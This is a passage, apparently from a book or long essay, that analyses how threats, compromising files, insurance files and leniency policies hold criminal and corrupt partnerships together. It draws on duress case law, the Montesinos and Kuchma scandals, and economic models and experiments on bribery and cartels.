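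Fleetwood also cites Penny Green, who studied British couriers and found "external pressure" from older, more powerful men in six of 130 women's cases, or about 5%. Such pressure need not include a threat to family. Both studies suggest that threats recruit only a minority, but 23 people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they had been a random sample of all mules, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 28%.

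Threats may matter more after someone has agreed to carry drugs than during recruitment. Fleetwood (2009), in *Women in the international cocaine trade*, a thesis based on 37 interviews with traffickers in Quito, found that most mules willingly made a verbal contract. Their contacts then watched and managed them and left them few choices. A count of people recruited by threat would not include a woman who volunteered, then changed her mind and was told her son would be harmed if she left.

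### Who is telling the truth?

Couriers may invent threats in the hope of a lighter sentence, as Fleetwood notes, or hide real ones because they fear for their families.

Suppose traffickers threaten ten of every 100 couriers. If five of those ten keep quiet about it and 18 of the other 90 falsely claim to have been threatened, the police will hear 23 claims, 18 of them false. Officers who doubt these claims will usually be right, but they will never hear from half of the real victims.

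Prisoners have less to gain from lying to a researcher after their trial, but they may still fear for their relatives or prefer not to see themselves as victims. Rutgers' *Drug Mules*, a review of Fleetwood's 2014 book, remarks that people often seen as victims typically presented themselves as having made their own choices. People who describe themselves this way may play down a threat. Prison interviews also leave out couriers who were never caught and any who were acquitted because they had been threatened.

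Arrest records cover many more people but contain less about their motives, and they can't show whose children had been threatened. A study of drug arrests at Heathrow airport between 1991 and 1997 found that 70% of those arrested were men. These records can correct the impression that most mules are women, though they also include people carrying their own drugs.

There is also an economic reason to expect threats to be uncommon. If a willing courier charges $10,000 to carry cocaine worth $50,000, a trafficker who uses threats instead saves the fee. But if the threats raise the chance that the courier goes to the police by more than 20 percentage points, the trafficker can expect to lose more than he saves, even before counting the risk of his own arrest. He will usually do better to pay, as long as he can find enough people like Frank. Howard's contact offered more money before he turned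 to threats.

### What courts accept as duress

Someone who commits a crime because of a threat may have the defence of duress. Juan Manuel Contento-Pachon, a taxi driver in Bogotá, said a passenger called Jorge offered him work as a driver, but the job turned out to be swallowing balloons of cocaine and carrying them to the United States. He said that when he refused, Jorge threatened to kill his wife and three-year-old child, and mentioned private details that Contento-Pachon had never told him. Contento-Pachon swallowed 129 balloons and flew to Los Angeles, where he agreed to a stomach X-ray at customs.

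The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984). The defence requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury, a well-grounded fear that someone will carry it out, and no reasonable chance to escape. The trial judge thought that Contento-Pachon could have gone to the police or fled in the weeks before the flight. The appeal court said a jury might believe that he feared the traffickers were paying the police. The jury might also find it unreasonable to expect him to leave his job and move a small child to somewhere the traffickers couldn't reach.

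One of the three appeal judges disagreed, pointing out that Contento-Pachon had often been away from the traffickers and that there was no evidence his family knew of the threats. The majority accepted that the evidence could support a conviction. It decided only that a jury should hear the defence, so the case doesn't establish that anyone threatened the family.

The defendant in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ibarra-Pino* (2011) told a similar story after agents arrested him at the border. He said that men who knew his wife's phone number had threatened to kill him and his family unless he drove a vehicle into the United States. The threats had begun about a week earlier, which made them more frightening but also gave him time to seek help. He could use the duress defence only if he offered evidence for every part of it.

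English courts are also wary. In the House of Lords case *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), the defendant had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said her boyfriend, who had boasted to him of several killings, and another man ambushed him outside his home. By his account, the boyfriend ordered him to burgle a house and threatened to harm him and his family if he refused, and the other man, who said he had a gun, drove him there. The jury convicted Hasan of aggravated burglary and the judge sentenced him to nine years.

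The trial judge had asked the jury whether Hasan voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to face threats. The House of Lords preferred a stricter test, under which someone who associates with criminals loses the defence if he ought to have foreseen the risk of compulsion, even if he did not. He need not have foreseen that they would make him commit crimes. The Lords also held that a defendant must reasonably expect the harm to follow immediately, or almost immediately, if he refuses, because with more time he can probably go to the police.

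According to *Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a defence of duress can rest on a threat against the defendant, his immediate family or anyone else for whose safety he reasonably feels responsible. The threat must be of death or serious injury, so a threat to reveal a secret is not enough, and duress is never a defence to murder. The threat must also be aimed at making him commit the particular crime he is charged with. In one case, a loan shark threatened a man and his girlfriend, and the man robbed several building societies to repay him. The defence failed because the loan shark had demanded money but hadn't told him to rob anyone.

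A defence based on threats can also be harder to make when the threats arise from a drug debt. In *Regina v Heath*, a 1999 English appeal, a man who owed money to a drug supplier said threats of violence had made him collect a consignment. His defence failed because he admitted putting himself in a position where threats were likely. Graham had sold cocaine for the people who later demanded payment, so an English court would probably have rejected his defence too.

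The rule about immediate harm makes the longest-lasting threats the least likely to support a defence of duress. A gang that can find someone's family at any time may control him for years, but he could have called the police during that time. The CPS cites a case where the defence failed because the defendant could have gone to the police at any point in two and a half years. Expecting this may be reasonable where the police can protect a family, but Contento-Pachon feared that the police were working for the traffickers.

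The rule denying the defence of duress to people who join criminals has a sensible aim, since a gang could otherwise give its members a defence simply by threatening them. The rule should also discourage people from joining. But it strengthens the gang's hold on a member who wants to leave after committing a crime under threat, because he can't expect the defence to protect him if he confesses.

### When the person in danger is the recruiter

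Olivia Brandford was 18 when police found her carrying 121 wraps of crack cocaine and heroin for her boyfriend, Dean Alford, who helped run a county lines operation. Nobody had threatened her directly, but she said he had broken down the night before and told her something bad would happen to him if he couldn't deliver the drugs. He asked her to carry some because there were too many for him.

The trial judge in *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016) ruled that duress had to come from a threat the defendant had experienced first-hand, because she feared that drug dealers would otherwise dupe their girlfriends into carrying drugs. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a crime boss can send a real threat through a messenger, but it upheld Brandford's conviction. Brandford had gone out alone to buy gloves for packing the drugs, and had suggested going to the police but hadn't gone. The judges also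 thought the danger of staying with Alford was obvious after a series of attacks that included his stabbing and the murder of his friend. They reduced her sentence from 28 months to 21, partly because she had been his dupe or under some pressure from him.

Alford didn't need to threaten Brandford, because she was afraid of losing him. Whether his own danger was real made little difference to how well this worked, as long as she believed him. (The jury rejected his claim of duress too.)

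The separate defence for victims of slavery and trafficking covers much subtler pressure. In *Charlotte Finch v R* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, the defendant said a man had groomed her as a child to work for him. The trial judge had told the jury that unspoken intimidation could amount to forcing someone to work, and so could a risk she perceived, even if nobody had threatened her. The jury still convicted her on five counts and acquitted her on seven others.

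### Families of imprisoned members

Threats against relatives can also keep people silent after an arrest. Gambetta and Przepiorka describe mafias that, when they suspect an imprisoned boss of informing, publicise where his family lives, which makes the family an easy target. The family stays at home, so the mafia doesn't have to guard or feed anyone, and it may not have to say anything that the police could record as a threat.

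Threats against relatives, like other threats, work only if obeying them reduces the danger. Suppose a prisoner counts the death of his family as a loss of 1,000, and the years he could save by testifying as a gain of 60. If testifying would raise the risk to them from 1% to 11%, it adds an expected loss of 100, so he stays silent. If the police can move the family and keep the risk after he testifies to 3%, it adds only 20, so he talks. He may also talk without protection if the group already suspects him so strongly that his family faces a risk of 8% whatever he does, because testifying then adds only 30. A mafia that publicises the address of someone it merely suspects may therefore lead him to become an informer.

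A prisoner's relatives are difficult to protect when there are many of them or they refuse to leave. Part of his family may side with the group in clans where relatives work together, as some did in the wiretap studies.

A family can also be a reason to testify. A magazine profile linked from Finimize, a finance newsletter, describes Emanuele, an imprisoned 'Ndrangheta member whose partner was expecting their first child. He wrote offering to cooperate with the Italian state. He said he wanted his daughter to have a life without the violence and corruption he had grown up with. He may have had less admirable reasons too, but his story shows how a child can weaken a group's hold over her father if he thinks that staying loyal won't protect her because she will be in danger for as long as he belongs to the group.

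A long prison sentence may also outweigh fear of the group. The Fifth Circuit (1998), another American federal appeals court, described a cocaine distributor, Espaillat, who lost $250,000 of his boss's money in an armed robbery. The boss summoned him to Colombia, where he was shown a severed arm still wearing the robber's watch and ring. The following year a court sentenced Espaillat to 20 years for drug offences, and he began to cooperate. According to the Fifth Circuit, his arrest hastened the group's downfall. The warning concerned his own safety, not his family's, so it may have been easier to ignore.

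A group that carries out a threat against someone's relative loses much of its hold over that person, who now has less to protect and may want revenge, though the group can still threaten any surviving relatives. Even seizing someone can lead others to go to the police. In *People v. Betancur*, a 1986 American case, kidnappers had taken a friend of a man who had cocaine. Despite the risk of arrest, he helped the police get a warrant to search the kidnappers' apartment and told them about the drugs. The police caught the kidnappers and, later that evening, arrested him for the cocaine.

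## Whom do secret files protect?

A boss who keeps evidence against an accomplice can threaten him without involving his family. But the evidence often incriminates the boss too, and somebody may steal it. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, had both problems. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power, demanded receipts, and filmed the meetings.

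### Bribes on video

In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used the receipts, the tapes and insiders' testimony to work out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000.

| Who took the money | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
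| The three biggest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

Montesinos could pay politicians less because he had many to choose from. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides and five others to stay in their parties and inform on them. If one had refused, he could have tried another. But he had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could expose him. He paid the most to the channels, which he couldn't replace, as the pay-and-replacement account would predict.

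No court would have enforced these deals. Montesinos usually paid by the month, so anyone who cheated him lost the payments still to come. His contract with one channel also included a hostage much like the bond in Williamson's model. Each month he paid the channel $500,000, and it gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the channel had done what it had agreed to do.

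The tapes were a less convenient hostage because Montesinos was in them too. He made sure that the camera caught people accepting the cash, and he told some of them that he was filming. But he couldn't expose a judge for one disappointing ruling without exposing himself, and McMillan and Zoido conclude that he could use the threat only if everything else collapsed. The bribe-takers could also denounce him, but they had only their word as evidence because he kept the tapes.

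His agents also hid cameras in a brothel, and he reportedly used the recordings to blackmail military officers. He wasn't in these tapes, so the officers couldn't use them against him.

It is hard to tell whether the bribery tapes kept anyone loyal, because the same people were also getting large monthly payments. Montesinos may have wanted the tapes partly as records, since he was dealing with more than 1,600 people. When Baruch Ivcher, who owned a television channel, began broadcasting investigations of Montesinos in 1997, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. Ivcher said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. Montesinos could punish Ivcher without a tape, although the case led to demonstrations in Lima and condemnation abroad.

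### What one leak did

On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman showed journalists a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's trusted bookkeeper, had taken the tape from his office.

Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But Channel N, a small cable channel he had never bribed, showed the tape repeatedly, and the other channels soon showed it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that those channels could hardly ignore something so many people had already seen. The threat may also have become weaker, because investigators would probably find the other tapes anyway if the government fell.

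Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and about 1,600 people in Montesinos's network faced criminal charges. The tape was one of several reasons for the collapse, as the economy had slowed and many Peruvians already believed that Fujimori had rigged his re-election that May. But Montesinos had been able to deny earlier newspaper allegations and accuse his critics in return, which was much harder when viewers could watch him counting out the money.

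### Can a file help the person in it?

Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, argue that a subordinate may be better off if his boss has compromising information (*kompromat* in Russian) about him. In their main example, a secret police chief tells a dictator whether a group is dangerous. The chief wants every group treated more harshly than the dictator does, so he is tempted to exaggerate the danger.

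As an invented example, suppose the dictator would treat a harmless group with a severity of 2 and a dangerous one with a severity of 8, while the chief would prefer 6 and 12. In the model, the chief's loss is the square of the gap between the severity he prefers and the severity the dictator chooses. If he truthfully reports that a group is harmless, the gap is 4 and he loses 16. If he calls the group dangerous and the dictator believes him, the gap is 2 and he loses 4. The dictator can work this out, and so ignores the chief's reports. If half of all groups are dangerous, the dictator treats every group with a severity of 5, and the chief loses 25 on average.

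Now suppose the dictator has a file on the chief and will release it if he catches the chief lying. If the chief expects to lose more from lying than the 12 he would gain, he tells the truth. The dictator can then believe him, and the chief's average loss falls from 25 to 16. The chief should welcome the file as long as he expects to lose less than 9 from leaks and mistaken accusations. A file might also help a drug courier by giving his boss a reason to believe him when he says the police have seized a parcel.

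Leaks are one of two drawbacks that Hübert and Little identify. The other is that outsiders may start to assume that everyone who works for the organisation is compromised. Leaking a file would then do little further harm to anyone's reputation, so the threat of a leak is weaker, and honest people become harder to recruit. This should matter less to a gang, whose members usually fear prison more than embarrassment.

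Stalin held compromising information on his secret police chiefs, ranging from alcoholism to the murder of a superior. He still removed two of them on suspicion of failing him, and one, Nikolai Yezhov, was later executed. The files evidently had not given Stalin enough reason to trust the two men.

### When the state keeps the files

In Ukraine under Leonid Kuchma, president from 1994 to 2005, the people collecting evidence of crimes also decided whether to prosecute them. The political scientist Keith Darden calls this system a "blackmail state". In Good Authority's *The Trump administration wasn’t rooting out corruption in Ukraine* (2019), he explains that Kuchma and his subordinates encouraged bribery and embezzlement, made sure that superiors got their share, and kept records of who had done what. Only the prosecutor general could bring criminal charges, and officials risked prosecution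 only if they showed disloyalty or took too much.

Darden's *The Integrity of Corrupt States* (2008), which compares 132 countries and examines Ukraine in detail, argues that corruption can strengthen a government's control over its officials. Permission to steal rewards them for obeying, and the theft gives their superiors grounds to prosecute them if they stop. Because the same crime gives an official both reasons to obey, it is difficult to say whether he does so for the money or from fear of prosecution.

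A gang boss who denounces an accomplice depends on police he doesn't control. Kuchma's government could make prosecution very unlikely for a loyal official and very likely for a disloyal one, so disloyalty raised the expected punishment from almost nothing to nearly the full penalty. The government could also present the punishment as ordinary law enforcement, whereas Montesinos could not have released a bribery tape so easily.

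Riabchuk (2018), in *Peculiar strength of a "weak state"*, argues that this system of blackmail replaced the Communist Party's supervision. Soviet institutions had never worked without that supervision, and after 1991 the government needed another way to make officials obey. Riabchuk thinks blackmail helped the government collect taxes and repress opponents but only postponed the reforms the country needed.

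The method outlasted Kuchma. Under a later president, Viktor Yanukovych, the chairman of the Supreme Court decided not to seek another term in 2011. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine*, Ukrainian experts claimed he agreed to this in return for an end to criminal charges involving his family. If they were right, the government got a judge out of its way without convicting anyone.

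### Files kept against the boss

Montesinos was a boss, but he also worked for Fujimori, whom his tapes could have destroyed. McMillan and Zoido think this is why Fujimori couldn't dismiss him. The archive was therefore also Montesinos's insurance file, evidence that a subordinate keeps against a boss as protection.

An insurance file can deter a boss only if he knows about it, believes it would damage him, can't seize it, and expects it to come out only if the keeper is harmed. Suppose he would lose 100 if it came out. He puts the chance of that at 80% if he has the keeper killed and 10% if he doesn't, so killing him adds an expected loss of 70. If the boss would gain 40 by silencing the keeper as a witness, he is better off leaving the keeper alone. But if he thinks there is only a 50% chance that the file exists, the added loss falls to 35, which is less than the gain, and the keeper is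 in danger.

Such a file is best suited to deter the murder of the accomplice who keeps it. Releasing it while he is alive would usually incriminate him too, but he can't go to prison if it comes out after his death. The boss therefore has more reason to fear its release after killing the accomplice than after failing to pay him his share of the loot, although the accomplice might still worry about what publication would do to his family.

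In September 2000 Fujimori panicked and threatened to fire Montesinos, who replied that with his tapes he could "set the prairie on fire". Fujimori may have feared this threat less than before, since he was already close to losing the presidency. Many Peruvians believe that Fujimori took several hundred of the tapes with him when he fled. If so, Montesinos's archive wasn't entirely safe from seizure.

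The size of the collection is uncertain too. Montesinos claimed from jail to have more than 30,000 videos. A room in Peru's Congress holds just over 1,600, and McMillan and Zoido think he was probably lying. The keeper risks very little by exaggerating, and the boss can't easily check the claim.

### Dead man's switches

A dead man's switch releases a file automatically if its keeper dies or disappears. (The name comes from train controls that apply the brakes if the driver lets go.) It avoids King Stephen's difficulty because nobody has to decide whether to carry out the threat after the keeper's death, and the boss can't persuade or frighten anyone into calling it off.

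A dead man's switch may release the file whenever its keeper goes silent, whatever the reason. If he has to confirm every week that he is alive, and there is a 1% chance each week that illness, arrest or forgetfulness will stop him, the chance of an accidental release within a year is about 41%. A longer delay would make accidents rarer but give the boss more time to find the file. Arrest is a particular problem for a criminal because the file might incriminate both him and the boss just when he has decided to say nothing, and the boss would reasonably regard the release as betrayal.

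A switch can also make the boss vulnerable to other people. If a rival knows about it, he can ruin the boss by killing the keeper. The boss might then have to protect a man he would rather get rid of.

A keeper who distrusts automatic arrangements can leave the file with friends or a lawyer. If he gives it to three people, each with a 70% chance of publishing it after his death, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But if each has a 5% chance of leaking it early in any given year, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 5% with one person to about 14% with three. More copies make the file harder to seize, but the keeper can never be sure of getting them all back if he and the boss make peace.

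Subordinates may be tempted to bluff, because even a file that doesn't exist may deter a boss. But if many of them bluff, bosses will stop believing even those who really have files. A subordinate with a file could show the boss a sample to prove that he has evidence, but this might help the boss work out where it came from and prepare a defence.

Timing also limits the protection a file gives. A subordinate who is still collecting evidence has no finished file to threaten his boss with, and the boss has a reason to strike at once if he finds out. A finished file can lose its value if the boss retires, the authorities learn the same facts elsewhere, or the public stops caring. The keeper's death can also weaken the evidence, since nobody else may be able to explain how he obtained it.

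### Recordings of a president

Evidence that insurance files protect people is thin. If a file works, the keeper stays alive and the file stays secret, so the known cases overrepresent failures and people who published for other reasons. A keeper who survives may also never have been in danger.

Mykola Melnychenko, one of Kuchma's bodyguards, is a well-known example of someone who published his secret recordings. He said he made them with a digital recorder hidden under a sofa in the president's office. *Investigation of crimes allegedly committed by high officials during the Kuchma rule* (Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, 2008), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, puts the recordings at more than 700 hours. Less than 20 minutes of what had become public concerned Georgiy Gongadze, a journalist whom police officers murdered in 2000. In them, voices said to belong to Kuchma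 and his officials discuss what to do about him, including "throwing him to the Chechens".

The recordings couldn't have protected Melnychenko while he was making them, because Kuchma didn't know about them. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2001) reported that Melnychenko left Ukraine on 26 November 2000, two days before the first excerpts came out. The United States gave him asylum the following year. Distance may have protected him more than the recordings did. By his own account, his motives were also more like a whistleblower's than a criminal accomplice's. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' report *Journalists Killed in 2000*, he says he never swore to carry out Kuchma's "criminal orders".

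His case does show how hard it can be to keep a file both safe and convincing. In September 2004 a Kyiv laboratory declared the recordings doctored, and three days later prosecutors admitted that it had tested copies. A proper examination needed the originals and the recorder, but Melnychenko was reluctant to hand them to prosecutors he didn't trust. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger added that he would have to testify about how and why he made the recordings. In 2005 he was considering testifying in a murder trial if someone could ensure his security, according to CPJ's *Ukrainian prosecutors report progress in the Gongadze case* (2005). If he had been killed, no other witness could have explained the recordings.

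Foreign governments didn't need as much proof as a court. An American laboratory founded by a former FBI audio specialist examined the recorded passages about selling radar equipment to Iraq. The United States accepted them as authentic and cancelled $55 million in aid. Kuchma's chief of staff argued that the recordings were manipulated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Widens Over Ukraine Tapes*. Kuchma waited out large protests over Gongadze's death and stayed in office for four more years.

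In March 2011 prosecutors charged Kuchma with abuse of power leading to the murder, and the Kyiv Post reported that they were considering the recordings as evidence. That October Ukraine's Constitutional Court ruled that charges could not rest on illegally obtained evidence, and a Kyiv court threw out the case in December. Kuchma has always denied wrongdoing.

### The WikiLeaks archives

In July 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, posted a large encrypted file labelled "insurance", which anyone could download but nobody could read without the key. That December its founder, Julian Assange, said that more than 100,000 people had encrypted copies of American diplomatic cables and other material, and that the most important parts would come out automatically if something happened to WikiLeaks.

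Governments therefore knew about the material and could not hope to seize every copy. But they couldn't tell how damaging the unread file was, or what Assange would count as "something". British police arrested him within days, and again in 2019 when he lost his refuge in Ecuador's embassy. No key to the insurance file is known to have become public either time. He may have thought that neither arrest was serious enough, or the file may have been partly a bluff, and nobody can show that it prevented anything worse.

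The cables came out in full because of a mistake. A book by two *Guardian* journalists printed a password that they believed had expired, but it still opened an encrypted copy of about 250,000 cables that was already circulating online. After people connected the password to the file in 2011, WikiLeaks published the whole collection itself, with the names of confidential sources left in.

A drug courier could encrypt a file as easily as WikiLeaks did, but he couldn't advertise it the same way without telling the police he was a courier. He would have to warn his boss privately, and the boss could then kill him before anyone else knew the file existed.

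### Letters from a dead gang leader

Ihor Honcharov was much closer to being a criminal accomplice. He was a former police officer who allegedly led the "Werewolves", a gang accused of kidnappings and murders. He claimed that the gang had killed Gongadze on the orders of the interior minister, Yuriy Kravchenko. According to documents described in The Independent's *Pressure piles on Ukrainian leader after leaks reveal attempts to cover up*, he repeatedly told interrogators he feared someone would murder him and make it look like suicide or illness. He left letters with his lawyer to be published if he died violently.

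Honcharov died in custody on 1 August 2003. Three days later the Institute of Mass Information received a package by ordinary post, marked "To be opened after my death", according to a news report reposted as Maidan's *arbuzy v kletke*. The head of a parliamentary inquiry and the human rights commissioner also received copies. The institute published excerpts the next day.

The release worked, but if someone murdered Honcharov, the letters had failed to protect him. The cause of death is disputed. Officials first blamed illness. The Independent reported that an autopsy had found he was injected with thiopental, an anaesthetic, which experts thought had probably killed him, and prosecutors then said he had died from a blow to the spine. CPJ (2003) had reported that he was cremated two days after his death without an autopsy.

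It isn't known whether the people Honcharov accused had heard about the letters. If they hadn't, the letters could not have deterred them. Even if they had, he had already made the same accusations to investigators, so the letters would reveal little that was new after his death. A deputy prosecutor general called the evidence "nothing new". Honcharov was also due to give evidence later that month (RFE/RL, 2003), so anyone who feared his testimony had a reason to act quickly.

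That September, the Kyiv Post reported that prosecutors' experts had confirmed that Honcharov wrote the letters. But a court later convicted three other police officers of the murder, and Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger concluded that the Werewolves had not been involved. Honcharov was dead by then and could not be asked why he had said they were.

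## Does leniency break shared guilt or enforce it?

A courier who hands the police a file on his boss usually incriminates himself as well. Leniency reduces or cancels his penalty. Governments offer it mainly to stop accomplices from trusting each other. But it can also strengthen the bond between them, because shared guilt binds partners only if each believes the other might report him, and a lighter penalty for the one who reports makes that easier to believe.

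### Why partners might race to report

Suppose two men run a fraud together, and each would pay a fine of 100 if convicted. If neither talks, the police have a 20% chance of catching them, and each man expects to make another 30. Without leniency, a man who reports the fraud pays 100 for certain and gives up the 30, so both keep quiet.

Now the state promises to let off whoever reports first and to fine the other in full. If both men go to the police, each has an even chance of getting there first. A man who trusts his partner completely will still keep quiet, because the 30 he expects to make is more than his expected fine of 20. But if he thinks his partner is more than one-in-six likely to report, he does better to report too. He knows that his partner is making the same calculation about him.

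Fear of being reported by a partner could in principle replace most police work. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) cites earlier work by Spagnolo which found that rewards for reporting could deter every criminal partnership that relies on future dealings. The state would rarely have to pay the rewards, since few people would form such partnerships.

An offer that only the first person can use may fail if the partners know little about each other. In *Criminal Networks, Market Externalities and Optimal Leniency*, Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti (2018) model two drug dealers who can each inform on their supplier and on each other. If both talk, each can expect only half of the amnesty. Suppose conviction means a loss of 100, and a dealer who stays silent has a 40% chance of conviction if the other testifies. He then expects to lose 40 by staying silent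 and 50 by talking, so even a full amnesty won't get both to talk. If the dealers knew enough about each other to raise that chance to 70%, both would talk. So the knowledge that lets members of a group punish each other can also make an amnesty more effective against them.

### How leniency can enforce a bribe

Buccirossi and Spagnolo found that leniency can have the opposite effect on people who expect to do business only once. In their model, a businessman wants an illegal favour from an official and has to pay first, so the official could keep the money and do nothing. To prevent this, the two can agree beforehand to create evidence of the deal, such as a signed agreement or photographs, which they both keep. They can be convicted only if this evidence exists, and a conviction would cost each of them a fine and whatever he had gained from the deal.

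Suppose the favour is worth 200 to the businessman, the bribe is 80, the fine is 100 for each man, and the authorities have a 0.2 chance of finding the evidence themselves.

If the official takes the bribe of 80 and does nothing, the businessman can report him or keep quiet. Keeping quiet carries an expected fine of 0.2 × 100, or 20. Without leniency, reporting would cost him the full 100, so he keeps quiet. The businessman expects the official to foresee this and cheat him, so he never pays the bribe.

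Now the law cuts the fine for anyone who reports to 10. A cheated businessman would rather pay 10 than risk an expected 20, so his threat to report is believable. An official who did nothing would therefore lose the bribe and pay a fine of 100. If he does the favour, he keeps the bribe of 80 unless the authorities find the evidence, and comes out 44 ahead on average. He could also report the deal himself, but he would then give up the bribe and pay 10, so he does the favour.

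The businessman then has no reason to report, because he would lose a favour worth 200. After paying the bribe and allowing for the risk of conviction, he expects to be 60 better off. Without the leniency, neither man would have risked the bribe.

The threat is believable if the reduced fine is no more than the expected fine for keeping quiet, which is 20 here, so a reduced fine of 50 is too high. A reward makes the threat more believable, but it can undermine the businessman's promise to keep quiet once he has received the favour. At that point, silence is worth (0.8 × 200) − (0.2 × 100), or 140, to him. If the state offers more than 140, he will report the official anyway, so the official will refuse to deal with him.

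| What the businessman gets for reporting | Reports if cheated? | Keeps quiet after the favour? | Does the bribe work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine of 100 | No | Yes | No |
| Fine of 50 | No | Yes | No |
| Fine of 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No fine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward of 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward of 150 | Yes | No | No |

The table assumes that only the businessman can get leniency. If the official would be fined only 10 and the businessman 50, they could reverse the order, with the official doing the favour first and threatening to report if the businessman didn't pay. A reduced fine of 50 for both men prevents the bribe in either order. So does a reward of more than 92 for the official, because that is the most he could expect to make from any bribe the businessman would pay.

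In the earlier formula, (h − w) × (d − q) × L > G, a moderate reduction raises h, the chance that a cheated partner reports, but leaves w, the chance that a partner reports someone who kept his word, close to zero. A very large reward raises both, so the bond fails.

The robber who goes home for the night could use the same threat. If the law would let him off lightly for reporting the robbery, he would not need proof of an old burglary to have a hold over the guard. The Brink's gang might have taken O'Keefe's letters from prison more seriously if he could have counted on the same leniency.

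Leniency can also strengthen some long partnerships. An official who has decided to stop taking bribes from a businessman might keep the last one and do nothing in return. If leniency makes the businessman willing to report him for this, the official's best way out is to report first and give up the money. Leaving is then less profitable, so he is more likely to stay.

The model leaves out anger and, in its basic form, violence. When Buccirossi and Spagnolo add a partner who enjoys violent revenge, he can enforce the deal without help from the law, and only a large reward will persuade the other side to report him. The model also doesn't show how common these arrangements are.

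### Experiments with bribes and cartels

Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016), in *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, ran the same experiment in Bonn and Shanghai to test whether milder punishment for the briber could help him enforce the deal. When both sides faced equal punishment, bribers were less likely to report officials, and officials were less likely to do the favour. In Shanghai, people also offered fewer bribes. The effects were smaller but remained when the instructions described the game as corruption.

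This supports the idea that officials keep their side of a bargain because they fear a report. It doesn't test the exact condition in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model, because a milder penalty for bribers is different from a discount for reporting. A briber who faced the same small fine whether or not he reported would still lose money by reporting, since he might pay nothing if he stayed silent. He might report anyway if he were angry enough.

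Anger seems to have mattered in a price-fixing experiment too. In *Fines, Leniency and Reward*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) compared several kinds of law against cartels, groups of sellers who agree to keep prices high. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised cartel prices. Players reported their partners to punish them, even though they were fined too. Buccirossi and Spagnolo's players would never do this, because it costs money and brings no benefit. Real accomplices may therefore have some hold over each other even when the law offers them nothing for reporting.

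Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Bigoni and colleagues think that players expected prices to fall after a report and a conviction, and so had more to lose by breaking their agreement. When players could earn rewards for reporting, prices fell to the level expected without any cartel. This fits the theory that large rewards can destroy agreements that survive smaller concessions. However, players in a laboratory do not fear violence, so they might report for smaller rewards than gang members would.

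Lambsdorff, in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, suggests another way to prevent bribes: make it safer for officials to cheat the people who bribe them. An official who took money in advance and did nothing in return could keep it and would face only mild punishment. Suppose that in the earlier example he could keep the 80 and the fine was only 5. Even if the businessman reported him, he would make 75, more than the 44 he expects from doing the favour. He would therefore cheat, and businessmen would learn not to pay. But officials could then make money by promising favours they never meant to do. Voters might also find it hard to understand why a corrupt official is allowed to keep a bribe.

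### Letting people who pay bribes go free

In 2011 the Indian economist Kaushik Basu proposed asymmetric punishment, in which the law punishes one side of an illegal deal less than the other to give the side punished less a reason to report. His proposal covered only "harassment bribes", which officials demand for something the payer is entitled to, such as a passport. Paying such a bribe would become legal, the official would face a heavier fine, and the payer would get the money back.

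This avoids the problem in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model because the payer doesn't lose the passport by reporting. He can't convincingly promise to keep quiet, since he would get his money back by breaking the promise. An official who foresees this has good reason not to ask for a bribe.

Jean Drèze, another economist, objected that legal bribes might come to seem morally acceptable. He also thought that slow courts and fear of the official would discourage people from reporting. Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested the proposal with Indian students who played officials and citizens for money. If the official provided a service honestly, both players earned 500 rupees. He could instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees. A citizen who refused to pay was left with 50. One who paid could keep quiet, with a 5% chance that the bribe would be detected,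 or report it, raising the chance to 40%.

In one version of the game, both players paid a fine of 250 rupees if the bribe came to light. In another, only the official paid it, and the citizen got the bribe back. One of the researchers wrote in ISBInsight, a business school magazine, that the share of citizens who reported demands rose from 25% in the first version to 59% in the second, while the share of officials who asked for a bribe fell from 38% to 24%.

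Fewer citizens reported bribes when an official who escaped punishment could retaliate by spending 50 rupees to take 150 from the person who had reported him. Reporting raised the chance of a refund by 35 percentage points, which was worth an average of 70 rupees to a citizen who had paid the maximum bribe. But the official had a 60% chance of escaping punishment, and if he was then certain to retaliate, the citizen could expect to lose 90 rupees. The citizen could therefore expect to gain money by reporting only if he thought the chance that an official who escaped would retaliate was below about 78%, or below about 39% for a bribe of 100 rupees.

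The refund seems to have mattered less. Abbink and colleagues also ran the experiment without it and concluded that people reported mainly because they wanted to, regardless of what they stood to gain. This would also explain why a quarter of citizens reported officials even when they exposed themselves to a fine by doing so. Each pair played only once, so the experiment may understate retaliation. A real official who expects to deal with more citizens may have a reason to punish one who reports, in order to deter the others.

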